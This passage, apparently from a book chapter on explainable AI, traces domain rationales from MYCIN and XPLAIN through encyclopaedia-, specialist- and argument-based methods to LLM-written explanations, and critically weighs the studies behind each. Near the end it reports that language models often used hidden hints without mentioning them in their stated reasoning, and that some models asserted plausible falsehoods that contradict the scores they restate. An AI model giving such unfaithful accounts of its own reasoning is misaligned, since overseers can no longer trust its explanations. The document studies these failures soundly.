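A domain rationale has to come from people or texts outside the model, because nothing inside the model records why specialists in a field care about an input. Builders of expert systems ran into this problem in the 1970s.

MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford University, advised doctors on antibiotics for infections such as meningitis. One of its rules was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under 8. Within months of joining the project in 1975, William Clancey wrote an essay asking why this rule was so hard to understand. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct.

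*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) supplied the missing steps. When a young child takes tetracycline, the drug settles in the growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. This change is undesirable, so doctors should choose another drug. The early steps are a causal rationale. The last step also depends on the judgement that people don't want black teeth, which is so widely shared that nobody states it.

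### What MYCIN could not explain

Doctors could get an explanation of any question MYCIN asked by typing "WHY", which displayed the rule that needed the answer. In one consultation, the program asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning a person with weak defences against infection. The doctor typed "WHY" three times and learned that the answer would help establish whether the patient's immune system was suppressed. That would help establish whether he was taking corticosteroids, which would help identify the bacteria causing his meningitis. The last rule in this chain links corticosteroids to *E. coli* and two other kinds of bacteria.

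After three explanations from MYCIN, the doctor still didn't know what steroids have to do with *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. MYCIN's explanations could not include this reason because nobody had entered it into the system.

The gap became obvious when Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, who had trouble remembering or applying rules that looked arbitrary. Clancey also points out that an expert who knows the reason for a rule can tell when to break it. His own accounts of the tetracycline rule provide an example, with an age limit of 8 in the earlier one and 7 in the later one. Without knowing the reason for the limit, a reader can't tell how much the difference matters. The danger is to growing bones and teeth, so either number is a rough guide to a child's stage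 of development.

Experts can't always supply a rationale. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had consciously taken. Clancey's explanation is that the steps between the evidence and the conclusion hardly vary from one patient to the next, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them. A rationale collected from a specialist may therefore be something she worked out only when asked, and it could be wrong even if her decisions are good.

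### How much of the reason to give

Many rules need very little explanation. Clancey found that some of MYCIN's rules were based on properties that identify a type of bacteria, such as its shape and whether it can grow without oxygen. Others were based on definitions or everyday facts, such as that male patients are not pregnant. He thought it was enough to point out the property, definition or fact. Similarly, once the applicant knows that the credit officer wants three instalments in reserve because this is the custom among underwriters, there is no hidden process left to describe, although she might reasonably ask whether it is a good custom.

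Causal rules are harder to explain because you can always add more detail. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could go on to describe how the drug binds to bone, and then the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey suggests stopping when the explanation reaches an idea that the reader already accepts. For most rules against prescribing a drug, that idea is an undesirable change to the body, such as nausea, diarrhoea or black teeth.

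A good explanation may become more general instead of more detailed. One MYCIN rule linked a low white blood cell count to three kinds of bacteria. Clancey explains that a low count is a sign of a suppressed immune system, which makes the patient a compromised host. Compromised hosts tend to get infections from bacteria already in their bodies, such as these three kinds. This explanation connects the blood test to the familiar idea that infections take hold when the body's defences are down, without describing what happens to individual cells.

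This approach also saves work. Clancey wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by fitting them into a single account of how infections happen. In this account, bacteria enter the body, travel to the site of infection, multiply and cause symptoms. For a rule about alcoholism, the program explained that heavy drinking lets bacteria from the mouth and throat into the lungs and also makes the patient more susceptible to infection. Most rules gave evidence for only one step in the account, so readers had to know enough medicine to supply the others.

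Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, tried to adjust the amount of detail in explanations automatically. They gave each concept in a causal chain a complexity rating and asked users to rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. A user with a rating of 3 who asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones learned that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If they asked for more detail, the program added that the gland's activity breaks down bone and that the extra calcium gets into the urine. Only users with a higher rating saw the biochemistry of the bone cells. All these explanations came from one causal chain, but someone first had to enter the chain and rate every concept in it.

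An explanation can satisfy people without being true. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists had already discredited this explanation when Clancey wrote about it, but he still thought it was a useful memory aid. Such an explanation does little harm to a student who wants to remember a sound rule, but it would be much less suitable for someone trying to work out whether a rule is sound.

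### Keeping the reasons while building the program

MYCIN's developers wrote down its rules but left out most of the reasons for them. William Swartout designed XPLAIN, which he published in 1983, to preserve such reasons. It produced a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. According to Wallis and Shortliffe, a medical expert gave information to a "Writer" program, which then built the advice program. XPLAIN's explanations drew on a model of the facts of the field, a set of principles for using those facts, and the Writer's record of its decisions.

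For example, the facts might include that low potassium makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis. One principle might be to check for anything that makes a patient more sensitive to a drug, and to lower the dose if there is any. The Writer could combine the two into an instruction to measure potassium before choosing a dose. If a doctor asked why potassium mattered, the record would show the fact and the principle behind the instruction. The program also recorded which kinds of user were likely to be interested in each piece of code, so doctors didn't have to read details that mattered only to programmers.

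In a system like this, the domain rationale is also a faithful explanation, because the program checks potassium because of that fact. If the fact were false, both the advice and the explanation would be wrong, and the doctor could notice the mistake. A machine learning model offers no such guarantee, so anyone who adds a rationale later must check separately whether it matches the rule. The disadvantage of Swartout's approach is that experts must state all the relevant facts and principles before the program can do anything.

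Even in a program built this way, the reasons wouldn't prove that the rules are right. Clancey writes that in the early 1980s he thought of a rule's justification as objective documentation of why it was correct. By 1993 he preferred to call it a design rationale, a record of why people built a model as they did. A good one should describe what went wrong when people used the previous version. He had come to think that people can give any number of reasons for or against a rule, depending on the circumstances in which they use it.

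The rule against giving tetracycline to young children exists because the drug can damage developing bones and teeth. That reason would still hold for a child with a dangerous infection that no other drug could treat, but following the rule might then be a mistake. A doctor who knows the reason knows what the rule protects against, but still has to decide whether that protection outweighs the risk of leaving the infection untreated.

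Clancey's later view is close to Selbst and Barocas's proposal that developers document their choices. A bank could record that it added savings as an input because an earlier model had been too optimistic about people with good incomes and no reserves. This would be a better reason than "the data supported it", though it wouldn't answer the applicant's question. Writing it down at the time takes little effort.

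### Sentences from an encyclopaedia

One way to find a domain rationale for a trained model is to search existing texts for something relevant to each input. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) wrote a program that combines sentences from Wikipedia with sentences about each input's role in the model. The program works with linear models or linear approximations of more complex ones.

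For each input $i$ and predicted class $y$, the program calculates two quantities:

$$\text{effect}_i=\theta_{y,i}\,x_i\qquad\qquad \text{importance}_i=\theta_{y,i}\,\bar{x}_{y,i}$$

Here $\theta_{y,i}$ is the model's weight for the input, $x_i$ is the input's value in this case, and $\bar{x}_{y,i}$ is its average value among past cases in class $y$. The effect is the input's contribution in this case, and the importance is the amount it would usually contribute to this prediction.

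Suppose a model adds one point towards "will repay" for every £100 of savings, and past borrowers who repaid had an average of £2,000. The importance of savings is 20. If the model predicts that someone with £300 will repay, the effect of savings is only 3. Savings usually do a lot to support this prediction, but here they did very little. Biran and McKeown call this "missing evidence", and it is one of nine roles an input can have:

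| | High positive effect | Low effect | High negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High positive importance** | Normal evidence | Missing evidence | Contrarian counter-evidence |
| **Low importance** | Exceptional evidence | Negligible | Exceptional counter-evidence |
| **High negative importance** | Contrarian evidence | Missing counter-evidence | Normal counter-evidence |

To separate high from low importance, the program finds the smallest group of inputs that together have more than 75% of the total, counting positive and negative importance separately. It then drops the negligible inputs and describes the rest with ready-made sentences, for example that an input "exhibits typical evidence in support of the prediction".

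The roles add useful information to a plain attribution. A short list would normally omit an input with a score near zero, but a loan officer may want to know that the model predicted repayment without the usual support from savings. But the roles describe only the model and its training data, so a reader could learn from them that savings are missing evidence, but not why savings would be evidence of repayment.

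The Wikipedia sentences are meant to fill this gap. The program looks for sentences whose subject is the input's name. It rejects any that are too long or contain more than one other proper noun, since these tend to need more context. It then picks a few that fit the inputs it has already described. The search runs only once for each model, so it adds almost no computation.

This search finds definitions rather than reasons. A sentence might explain that a company's price–earnings ratio is its share price divided by its earnings per share. This would help a reader who had never heard of the ratio, but it wouldn't explain why a high ratio might come before a fall in the share price. None of the program's filters check whether a sentence gives a reason. Some inputs also have names that don't match anything in an encyclopaedia, so the program can't provide any explanation for them.

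Biran and McKeown tested the explanations with a model that used 23 inputs to predict whether a company's shares would be worth more in ten trading days. They showed its predictions for 487 large American companies, with the names removed, to 33 people with no special investing experience. Each prediction came in four versions, and the participants gave 1,948 answers in total. They chose whether to buy or avoid each stock, and the two who made the most imaginary money won a bonus.

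| | Prediction only | With chart | With text | With chart and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 23.85% | 28.67% | 29.10% | 32.17% |
| Purchases that rose in price | 56.57% | 63.16% | 64.57% | 68.09% |
| Answers that the information helped | 45.79% | 78.44% | 75.36% | 84.39% |
| Average satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 2.54 | 3.17 | 3.21 | 3.38 |

Adding the text to the chart increased correct decisions by 3.5 percentage points, which Biran and McKeown report as statistically significant. People also liked the combination best. The text alone was not significantly better or worse than the chart alone.

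But these accuracies are very low. Tossing a coin would have been right about half the time, and buying every stock would have been right 79% of the time, because the published accuracy, precision and recall together imply that 79% of the stocks rose during those two weeks. Even when people saw both the chart and the text, only about 68% of the stocks they bought rose, compared with about 84% of those they avoided.

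In a rising market, anything that made people less cautious would have improved their scores. The same figures imply that people bought about 22% of the stocks when they saw only the prediction and 31% when they saw the chart and the text. Buying that many more stocks at random would account for most of the improvement over the prediction alone, though for only about a third of the improvement from adding text to the chart. (Biran and McKeown also report that people who saw only the prediction agreed with the model 85% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with buying 22% of the stocks, since they also write that the model predicted about as many rises as falls.)

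The experiment can't show that the Wikipedia sentences contributed to any effect the text had, because the text always combined them with the sentences about roles. A version with only the sentences about roles would have been easy to include and would have provided the most interesting comparison.

### A sentence from an actuary

A specialist can write reasons for inputs that an encyclopaedia only defines. Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, designed a web page that explains the price of car insurance. Each input has a card that shows the customer's value and its SHAP score at the top, in green if the input lowered the price and red if it raised it. The bottom of the card has a short text by an actuary, a specialist in calculating insurance risks, about how the input can affect the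 price.

Bove and colleagues argue that specialists should write domain rationales, rather than have a program extract them from data. They also intend each text to explain how an input might matter in general, whatever its value, so a customer whose car raised the price sees the same words as one whose car lowered it. The actuary therefore writes only one text per input, however many customers there are.

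Eighty people aged 18 to 35 who knew little about AI or insurance tested the page. They advised an imaginary customer called Marianne, who was 43 and shared her car with her 21-year-old daughter. While looking at the page, they marked each of 22 statements about her price as "true", "false" or "don't know".

A quarter of the participants saw cards with only the scores, and another quarter saw cards with added context. The other two groups, one with the context and one without, could also sort the cards and look up prices for other values.

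| | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cards | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| Context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| Sorting and examples | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| Context, sorting and examples | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Context alone added about one and a half correct answers. Across all four groups, people with context averaged 15.49 correct answers and people without it averaged 14.34, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). The effect on satisfaction was much clearer (p = .0003). Bove and colleagues suspect that low expectations explain part of this effect, because people think of insurance as a secretive industry and may be grateful for any openness.

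It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the actuary. The context also included an introduction to how the model sets prices and how to read the cards, and a card stating that the model doesn't use the customer's gender. Bove and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants to separate the effects of the three additions.

The statements make it harder still to credit the actuary. They covered whether an input affected Marianne's price, whether it raised or lowered that price, and whether it would have the same effect for someone else. These are all questions about the model, which the introduction and the gender card could help people answer directly. A question about why insurers care where a car is parked would have tested the actuary's contribution better, but none of the three types of statement covered such reasons.

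### Arguments about a particular case

*Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2025) describes a method that can give a reason why one consideration outweighed another in Marianne's case, which an actuary's general sentence can't do. The method borrows from the way lawyers argue from precedents, and sets up an imaginary debate in which one side defends the model's prediction and the other attacks it.

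Their running example is a model that predicts whether a violent incident was terrorism. Suppose it predicts terrorism for an attack with 10 casualties and a sophisticated weapon. The debate would go as follows:

1. The defender cites a similar incident from the past, which was terrorism. It had 5 casualties and a simple weapon.
2. The attacker replies that the new incident involved a sophisticated weapon. In this example, such weapons count against terrorism because they might suggest a targeted assassination.
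3. The defender replies that the higher number of casualties makes up for the weapon.

The third step needs domain knowledge, since someone has to decide that casualties can outweigh weapons. An earlier version of the method left this open. Peters and colleagues represent the knowledge as a conditional preference between groups of inputs. For example, casualties might outweigh the weapon only if there were at least 4 of them. A specialist could add an exception for extremely sophisticated weapons, and an exception to that exception if there were at least 30 casualties. Specialists could also record their disagreements, such as when a later statistical analysis overturned an opinion based on experience.

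This explanation fits the case much more closely than an encyclopaedia or an actuary's general sentence. It uses the numbers from this incident, and a reader who disagrees can point to the exact step they reject. For instance, they might accept that casualties matter but think 10 is too few to outweigh such a weapon.

It is also much more work. Specialists might have to write dozens of preferences, so Peters and colleagues propose a way to find candidates automatically. A program first learns a set of simple if-then rules from the data. For each rule, it takes the past cases that meet the rule's conditions and calculates how much each group of inputs influenced the original model, using squared SHAP scores. It proposes that group $A$ outweighs group $B$ under those conditions if

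$$\frac{\bar\varphi_A-\bar\varphi_B}{\bar\varphi_B}>\delta$$

Here $\bar\varphi_A$ and $\bar\varphi_B$ are the average influence of the two groups, and $\delta$ is a threshold the user chooses. If $\delta$ is 1, for example, group $A$ must have more than twice the influence of group $B$.

Peters and colleagues tried this on records of terrorist incidents since 1997, with a model that predicted whether an incident was a suicide attack. They considered only the eight most important inputs, in groups of up to three. The program learned 56 rules, and it could have proposed 115,192 different preferences. No specialist could check more than a small fraction of these, so the threshold has to remove nearly all of them.

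A more basic problem is that these candidates come from SHAP scores, so they aren't domain knowledge yet. If the model relies too heavily on casualties, the program will generate a candidate preference that ranks casualties above other inputs, and the defender can then use it to justify the model's predictions. Peters and colleagues intend specialists to debate and modify the candidates, and this review could turn a fact about the model into a domain rationale. If a police force skipped the review, the explanation would present patterns in the model as expert opinion.

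The method can also justify any prediction. When no preference applies, the defender may reply, without giving a reason, that the differences don't matter. Peters and colleagues call this somewhat unsatisfactory but necessary, because it guarantees that the defender always wins. So the existence of a justification isn't a sign that the prediction is correct. Readers would have to check whether the defender won by giving real reasons.

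### Arguments in a conversation

*Towards a Deeper Understanding* (Feustel, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that lets people ask for domain rationales in conversation. When someone asks why the model reached its prediction, the program shows a chart of Shapley values and offers to explain why the top input is relevant. If they accept, it picks an argument from a tree. The root of each tree is a general claim, such as that savings are relevant to getting credit, and the branches contain arguments that support or attack the claims above them.

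The researchers first tried to collect these arguments with a program that extracts them from documents, but the web pages they found on credit rarely addressed questions such as why savings matter, and the pages on diabetes were too technical. They therefore had language models write short texts that answered such questions directly, although this practice has its own problems. They checked the sources by hand, simplified the wording, removed irrelevant arguments and repaired the trees. This left 52 arguments about credit and 60 about diabetes, with at least six for each input.

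The program had plenty of arguments but chose among the branches at random, so people could get an irrelevant one. In a sample conversation, a user asks how the duration of a loan affects the chance of approval. The program replies that lenders might look more favourably on larger loans if they are for home improvements or expanding a business. This may be true, but it is about the loan's amount and purpose, not its duration.

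Feustel and colleagues tested the system with 80 people in the UK. Each had one conversation about credit and one about diabetes, and could ask for domain arguments in only one of them. The researchers gave some participants an accurate model and the others a model trained on reversed answers, which made it systematically wrong. They expected the domain arguments to help people notice the reversed model's errors and agree with it less.

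For credit, the opposite happened. People who asked for domain arguments rated their agreement with the reversed model 4.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.30 for those who didn't. This was the only difference in agreement or plausibility that remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. With the accurate credit model, the averages were 3.67 for people who asked and 3.56 for those who didn't. With the accurate diabetes model, people who asked agreed more, at 4.19 compared with 3.62, but the difference could have been due to chance.

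These results don't show that the arguments persuaded people to accept a bad model. The 4.15 comes from only 13 conversations, and the researchers compared people who had asked for arguments with everyone else, including some who could have asked but didn't. People already inclined to agree with the system may have been more willing to ask for its arguments. Comparing everyone who had access to the arguments with everyone who didn't would have avoided this problem.

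Still, there was no sign that domain arguments helped people notice that a model was wrong, possibly because of how the trees work. An argument that savings are relevant to getting credit holds equally whether a model counts savings in someone's favour or against them, so it can appear next to a model that has the relationship backwards.

The domain arguments also changed what people asked about. People used counterfactual explanations in 71% of conversations without the arguments, but in only 36% when they were available. This comparison is based on access, so it doesn't have the same weakness. People who could hear about lending in general spent less time finding out how this particular model behaved. Counterfactuals were one of the few ways they could have discovered that the model was reversed, for instance by learning that lower savings would have got them the loan.

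### Cost, coverage and fit

These sources mostly trade the amount of work they require against how well the rationale fits the case:

| Source of the rationale | Work required | What it covers | Fit to the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and principles used to build the program (XPLAIN) | Experts state them before the program exists | The steps derived from them | Gives the reason for the step the program took |
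| Encyclopaedia sentences (Biran and McKeown) | An automatic search | Only inputs with a suitable entry | Same sentences available for every case |
| A specialist's sentences (Bove and colleagues) | One short text per input | Every input | Same text for every value |
| Trees of arguments (Feustel and colleagues) | Generating, checking and editing texts | Every input, with several arguments each | Same arguments for every case, chosen at random |
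| Preferences with conditions (Peters and colleagues) | Specialists write or review each preference | Only the combinations they have considered | Depends on the values in the case |

Writing rationales takes much more work when they have to fit the case. The model in the job centre experiment had 95 inputs, so a specialist could cover it with 95 general sentences. She would need 190 if she wrote separate sentences for when an input raises and lowers the predicted risk. Explaining how inputs work together in pairs would mean covering another 4,465 combinations. A bank could reasonably commission the first two sets for a model it expects to use for years, but hardly the third.

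Covering both directions would be worth the extra work. For the pneumonia model, a general sentence about asthma would probably explain that it makes breathing problems more dangerous. That is medically sound, but next to an attribution showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk, it would confuse readers or lead them to misread the score.

It also matters when the specialist writes the rationale. If she sees the model's scores first, she can probably think of a reason for whatever they show, as people did with the snow behind the wolves. If she first writes down which way each input should push the prediction and why, a disagreement with the model becomes informative. A doctor who had expected asthma to raise the risk would see that the model lowered it, and would have reason to check the hospital records before anyone used the prediction to decide which patients to treat first.

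## Can a language model write the rationale?

A language model can quickly write a reason for every input in every case, which a specialist could hardly do. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) spent about $8 to have OpenAI's GPT-4o write and grade 2,197 short explanations. At that price, covering all 4,465 pairs of inputs in the job centre model would cost about $17. Checking whether the reasons are right is much harder than generating them.

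The usual procedure starts with a trained model and its attributions. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a prompt that described the data and each input, explained Shapley values, and stated the model's prediction and whether it was correct. It also included a table of the case's values and scores. They asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that covered the most important inputs and ended with a summary.

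One of the stories explained why a model predicted that a student would fail mathematics. Another explained why a model would refuse a man a loan. Both mix facts from the table with additions:

| Part of the story | What it is based on |
|---|---|
| The student's health is "quite poor" | A value in the table |
| This "could be affecting their ability to focus on academics" | Nothing in the table: an added reason |
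| A short journey to school and extra classes "hint at an effort to improve academically" | Two values, with an added interpretation |
| The man's overdrawn account counted most against him | A score |
| The model saw "some risk" in his credit history | A score, with no added reason |
| He lives in his own house | Nothing: the table lists him as renting |

The second row looks like a causal rationale, but GPT-4 based it only on general knowledge. The third row is a poor inference, since living near a school is hardly a sign of effort. The fifth is the most careful, because the story reported that the man's repayment of his existing loans on time had counted against him, without making up an explanation.

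### Convincing stories

The 66 people without data science training found these stories convincing 93% of the time, compared with 78% for the 36 data scientists. Five of the data scientists objected that the stories relied on assumptions that weren't necessarily correct, and one wrote that a story was "postulating beyond the facts".

Martens and colleagues also asked 68 people questions about a credit model, some with a story and some with a chart of Shapley values. With a story, 84% chose the best one-sentence summary of why an applicant got a good or poor rating, compared with 34% with a chart. When asked how a change in two inputs would affect the decision, 65% were right with a story and 49% with a chart. The difference on a third question was not significant.

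The first result is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt included an instruction to end each story with a summary. Each question also used a different applicant, so some of the differences may come from some cases being easier than others. None of the questions tested whether the reasons GPT-4 added were true.

Another experiment shows how little a convincing story depends on evidence about the model being explained. Martens and colleagues took photographs that an image classifier had misclassified and blurred one part at a time until the answer changed. The classifier had mistaken a lighthouse for a missile, and blurring a cloud changed its answer. Given this result, GPT-4 suggested that the cloud resembled the trail of a missile launch. Without it, GPT-4 suggested that the lighthouse had the elongated shape of a missile.

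People rated the stories that used the blurring result at least as convincing as their own explanations 75% of the time, compared with 67% for stories written without it. So GPT-4 could usually match people's own explanations without any evidence about what had influenced the classifier.

### Checking a story against its scores

The parts of a story that restate the table are easy to check. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) used a second language model to extract each input's rank, its value, and whether it raised or lowered the prediction. The model also extracted any "assumption", an added reason such as that people don't appreciate aggressive play in football. A simple program then compared the rank, value and direction with the table.

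Researchers tested four language models from 2024 on 60 cases about football, credit and school results. Depending on the model and the run, the models' stories gave the correct direction for 96% to nearly 100% of inputs and the correct rank for 82–98%. The researchers' own stories scored about 97% on direction and 94–97% on rank, so the models were roughly as accurate as the researchers.

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, used the same kind of check to find errors and had a language model rewrite the stories that contained them. They deliberately started with the worst of four sets, 100 stories from an older DeepSeek model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, the number of stories with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. When they also asked for smoother writing, the stories became less faithful on four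 of the five datasets, as measured by rank accuracy.

These checks compare the story only with the table. If the scores come from conditioning and the reader takes them as a description of the program, even a story that matches the table perfectly will mislead. The checks also don't cover the assumptions, the only part that could contain a causal or domain rationale.

Zytek and colleagues kept most added reasons out of the explanations by asking for plain restatements. One example is that a house's 2,090 square feet of living space increased its predicted price by about $16,400. They used GPT-4o to grade the results, and on a test set its accuracy grades agreed with people's 96% of the time. But it marked down a correct sentence saying that broad gills and no odour made a mushroom more likely to be poisonous. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training had made GPT-4o cautious about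 mushrooms. It may instead have graded the sentence against what it had learned about mushrooms, not against the scores the sentence restated.

### Scores that defy common sense

Language models sometimes override the scores. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the direction of every score before putting the table into the prompt, so that scoring goals, for example, appeared to reduce a football team's chance of an award. A faithful story would have kept the reversed directions, but the models restored the original direction for 15–31% of inputs, depending on the model, compared with about 4% expected from the usual error rate. In the school data, they did this most often for the number of classes a student had failed, where the reversed score was especially hard to justify.

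This happens with real scores too. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used language models to generate stories for 400 people who had received unfavourable predictions about credit, employment, school or law school. Each story had to explain the three most influential inputs.

| Language model | Correct values | Correct directions | Correct ranks |
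|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large (2512) | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Most of the wrong directions were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call "plausible falsehoods", which sound reasonable but contradict the scores. In 86% of them, the story presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the bad decision. The two small models did this with more than half of the favourable inputs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. The problem is much smaller in better models, but a company that needs millions of explanations may well choose a cheap model.

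For example, a model that predicted which employees would leave their jobs counted one to five years of experience in an employee's favour in every case. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 stories, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". More women than men had one to five years of experience, so the stories got the direction of the most important input right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

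Some errors came from asking for an explanation that the scores couldn't provide. The school model assigned extra classes to any student with more than a 10% predicted chance of failing. In a third of these cases, all three top inputs pointed towards passing. The two Mistral models then described strengths as risks, and wrote to students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". A faithful explanation would have been that the three inputs lowered the risk, but not below the cut-off.

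### True of students, false of the model

An added reason can be true and still be the wrong explanation. In the school data, GPT-4o mini told some students that their health was very bad, which "can significantly affect your ability to focus and perform well in school". This sentence makes three claims:

1. The student's health is very bad. This is correct, because it is in the student's record.
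2. Poor health can make it harder to do well at school. This is a reasonable claim about the world.
3. Poor health is part of the reason for this prediction. The sentence only implies this, and it is false, because the model never received the health rating.

Van den Bulck and colleagues changed students' health ratings to bad and left everything else alone. GPT-4o mini then mentioned health in 44% of its stories, up from 2%, although the prediction and scores were the same and the prompt stated that the prediction model didn't use health. A student who believed such a story might expect treatment to improve the prediction, but it would do so only if it changed something the model did use, such as the number of absences.

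This mistake is easy to catch because health wasn't an input. If the model had used health, the mistake would be much harder to catch, since the story could match every score and still give a reason unrelated to how the model used health.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to check the assumptions with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds a piece of text:

$$\text{PPL}=\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\Bigr)^{-1/N}$$

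Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability that the language model assigns to token $i$ given the tokens before it. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers rewrote 47 assumptions by hand to make them unreasonable, the perplexity rose for 42 of them.

But the measure failed on stories from the reversed scores. Their assumptions should have been less reasonable, yet perplexity fell for two of the four models. The language models had probably found natural-sounding reasons for the reversed scores instead of stating the opposite of the usual reason. He and Martens also found perplexity uninformative. Even if it had worked, perplexity would have measured how familiar a reason sounds, which is closer to plausibility than to truth.

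*DISSOLVR* (2026) reports another test, on a model that predicts how well chemicals dissolve. It compares the stories a language model wrote from the trained model's scores with those it wrote from the scores of an untrained version with random settings. The two sets had little in common, which is good evidence that the scores influenced the stories, but does not show that the stories are "strictly faithful", as the paper claims. The untrained model had learned no chemistry, so any chemical reasons in the stories about it must have come from the language model. A language model that can produce a reason for any set of scores would also pass this test.

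### Starting from an expert's causal model

A language model might give better reasons if it started from a causal graph. Twitchell, Katsirelos and colleagues (2025) tried this with French breadmaking in *Explaining Complex ML Models to Domain Experts Using LLM & Visualization*. They used a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows into it. An algorithm learned the arrows from 287 observations of 27 qualities, such as how sticky the dough was. Experts had divided breadmaking into six stages, and the algorithm could not draw arrows from a later stage to an earlier one. Users could add or remove arrows and estimate the effects of interventions, and a GPT-4 assistant explained the results.

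Three modellers and one specialist in breadmaking tried the system. Two found the assistant useful for summarising what they had done but thought its answers were too long. Its answers to questions about bread itself were not useful. The answers also changed with small details, such as whether the variables had English or French names. With only four participants, the study can identify problems but can't show how common they are.

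One of the published answers is too long, but its more serious mistake is a causal claim that the evidence doesn't support. A test had shown that the colour and thickness of bread were still related after controlling for crispiness. The assistant reported this correctly, then warned that changing the colour might unintentionally change the thickness. Twitchell and colleagues describe the answer as an accurate interpretation of the test, but the test doesn't show that colour affects thickness. Longer baking might affect both. Or colour and thickness might both affect crispiness, making it a collider, and controlling for it could have created the relationship. The application's tool for estimating the effects of interventions would have been a better way to answer the question.

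### Models that explain their own answers

So far, the language model has been explaining another program, and its explanation could be checked against a table of scores. There is usually no such table when a language model explains its own answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that these self-explanations are "questionably faithful", partly because a language model generates them the same way as any other text, without access to information about how it produced the answer.

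This argument is most convincing for explanations that the model writes after answering. Reasoning that it writes before answering can affect the answer, because the model reads its own words as it continues, but that reasoning may still leave out something important.

Researchers can test for such omissions by adding a hint to a question. Suppose a model normally answers B, but switches to C when the prompt mentions that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model then argues for C without mentioning the professor, its reasoning has left out something that changed the answer. This is a test by intervention, because the hint is the only difference between the two prompts.

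*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises the main results. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that language models often relied on hidden cues without mentioning them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated this kind of test with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These models also usually did not mention the cues, even when the cues had clearly influenced their answers.

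If the stated reasoning leaves out a hint that the model used, the reasoning is incomplete, but the rest of it may still have influenced the answer. Other researchers have studied when the reasoning guides the answer and when it only describes an answer that was already settled. For example, you can make the model answer before it has finished reasoning. If the answer is always the same, the later steps probably weren't needed.

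*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that the existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and small changes in wording can affect them, so a single switch from B to C might be chance. This is a good reason to run each version of the question many times, but it doesn't explain why models so often fail to mention hints that clearly influenced them.

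People have a similar problem. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched. Like the doctors who struggled to justify their rules to Clancey, a credit officer might come up with her reasons after making the decision.

Tests that use human reasons as the standard don't solve this problem. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which people highlight the words in a text that could justify a decision, and researchers compare a model's explanation with those words. The survey rightly classes this as a test of plausibility, since a model could highlight the same words as people but have based its decision on others.

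### Reasons as hypotheses

The best argument for these rationales is that they can be useful even if they don't explain the decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* accepts that a fluent rationale can suggest a possible reason or a hypothesis to test, but objects to treating it as the source of the decision.

Zytek and colleagues give an example of what they hope future systems will do. A model predicts a higher price for a house because it was built in 1930, and a language model adds the explanation that older houses in this market are worth more because of their better building materials and unique history. If the price model had found an unexpected pattern, such a suggestion could help people understand it.

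You could test this suggestion on the model by changing the year to 1900. If the predicted price fell, the model would not simply be adding value for age. Perhaps most of the houses from around 1930 in its records were in an expensive suburb. Checking whether buyers pay more for old building materials would require evidence about houses, which the model's output can't provide.

The language model could also retrieve documents and cite them, which Twitchell and colleagues suggest for future versions of their assistant. A reader could then check whether surveyors think that old houses have better materials. This would make claims about the world more reliable, but documents about houses can't show how a particular model uses the year.

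The tendency to correct strange scores could be useful if the language model, like a specialist, wrote down its expectations before seeing the scores. GPT-4o mini would presumably have expected employees with little experience to be more likely to leave. The scores showed the opposite, so someone at the company could have looked into why before anyone received an explanation. None of these studies had the model write down its expectations first.

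## Do causal and domain rationales improve people's decisions?

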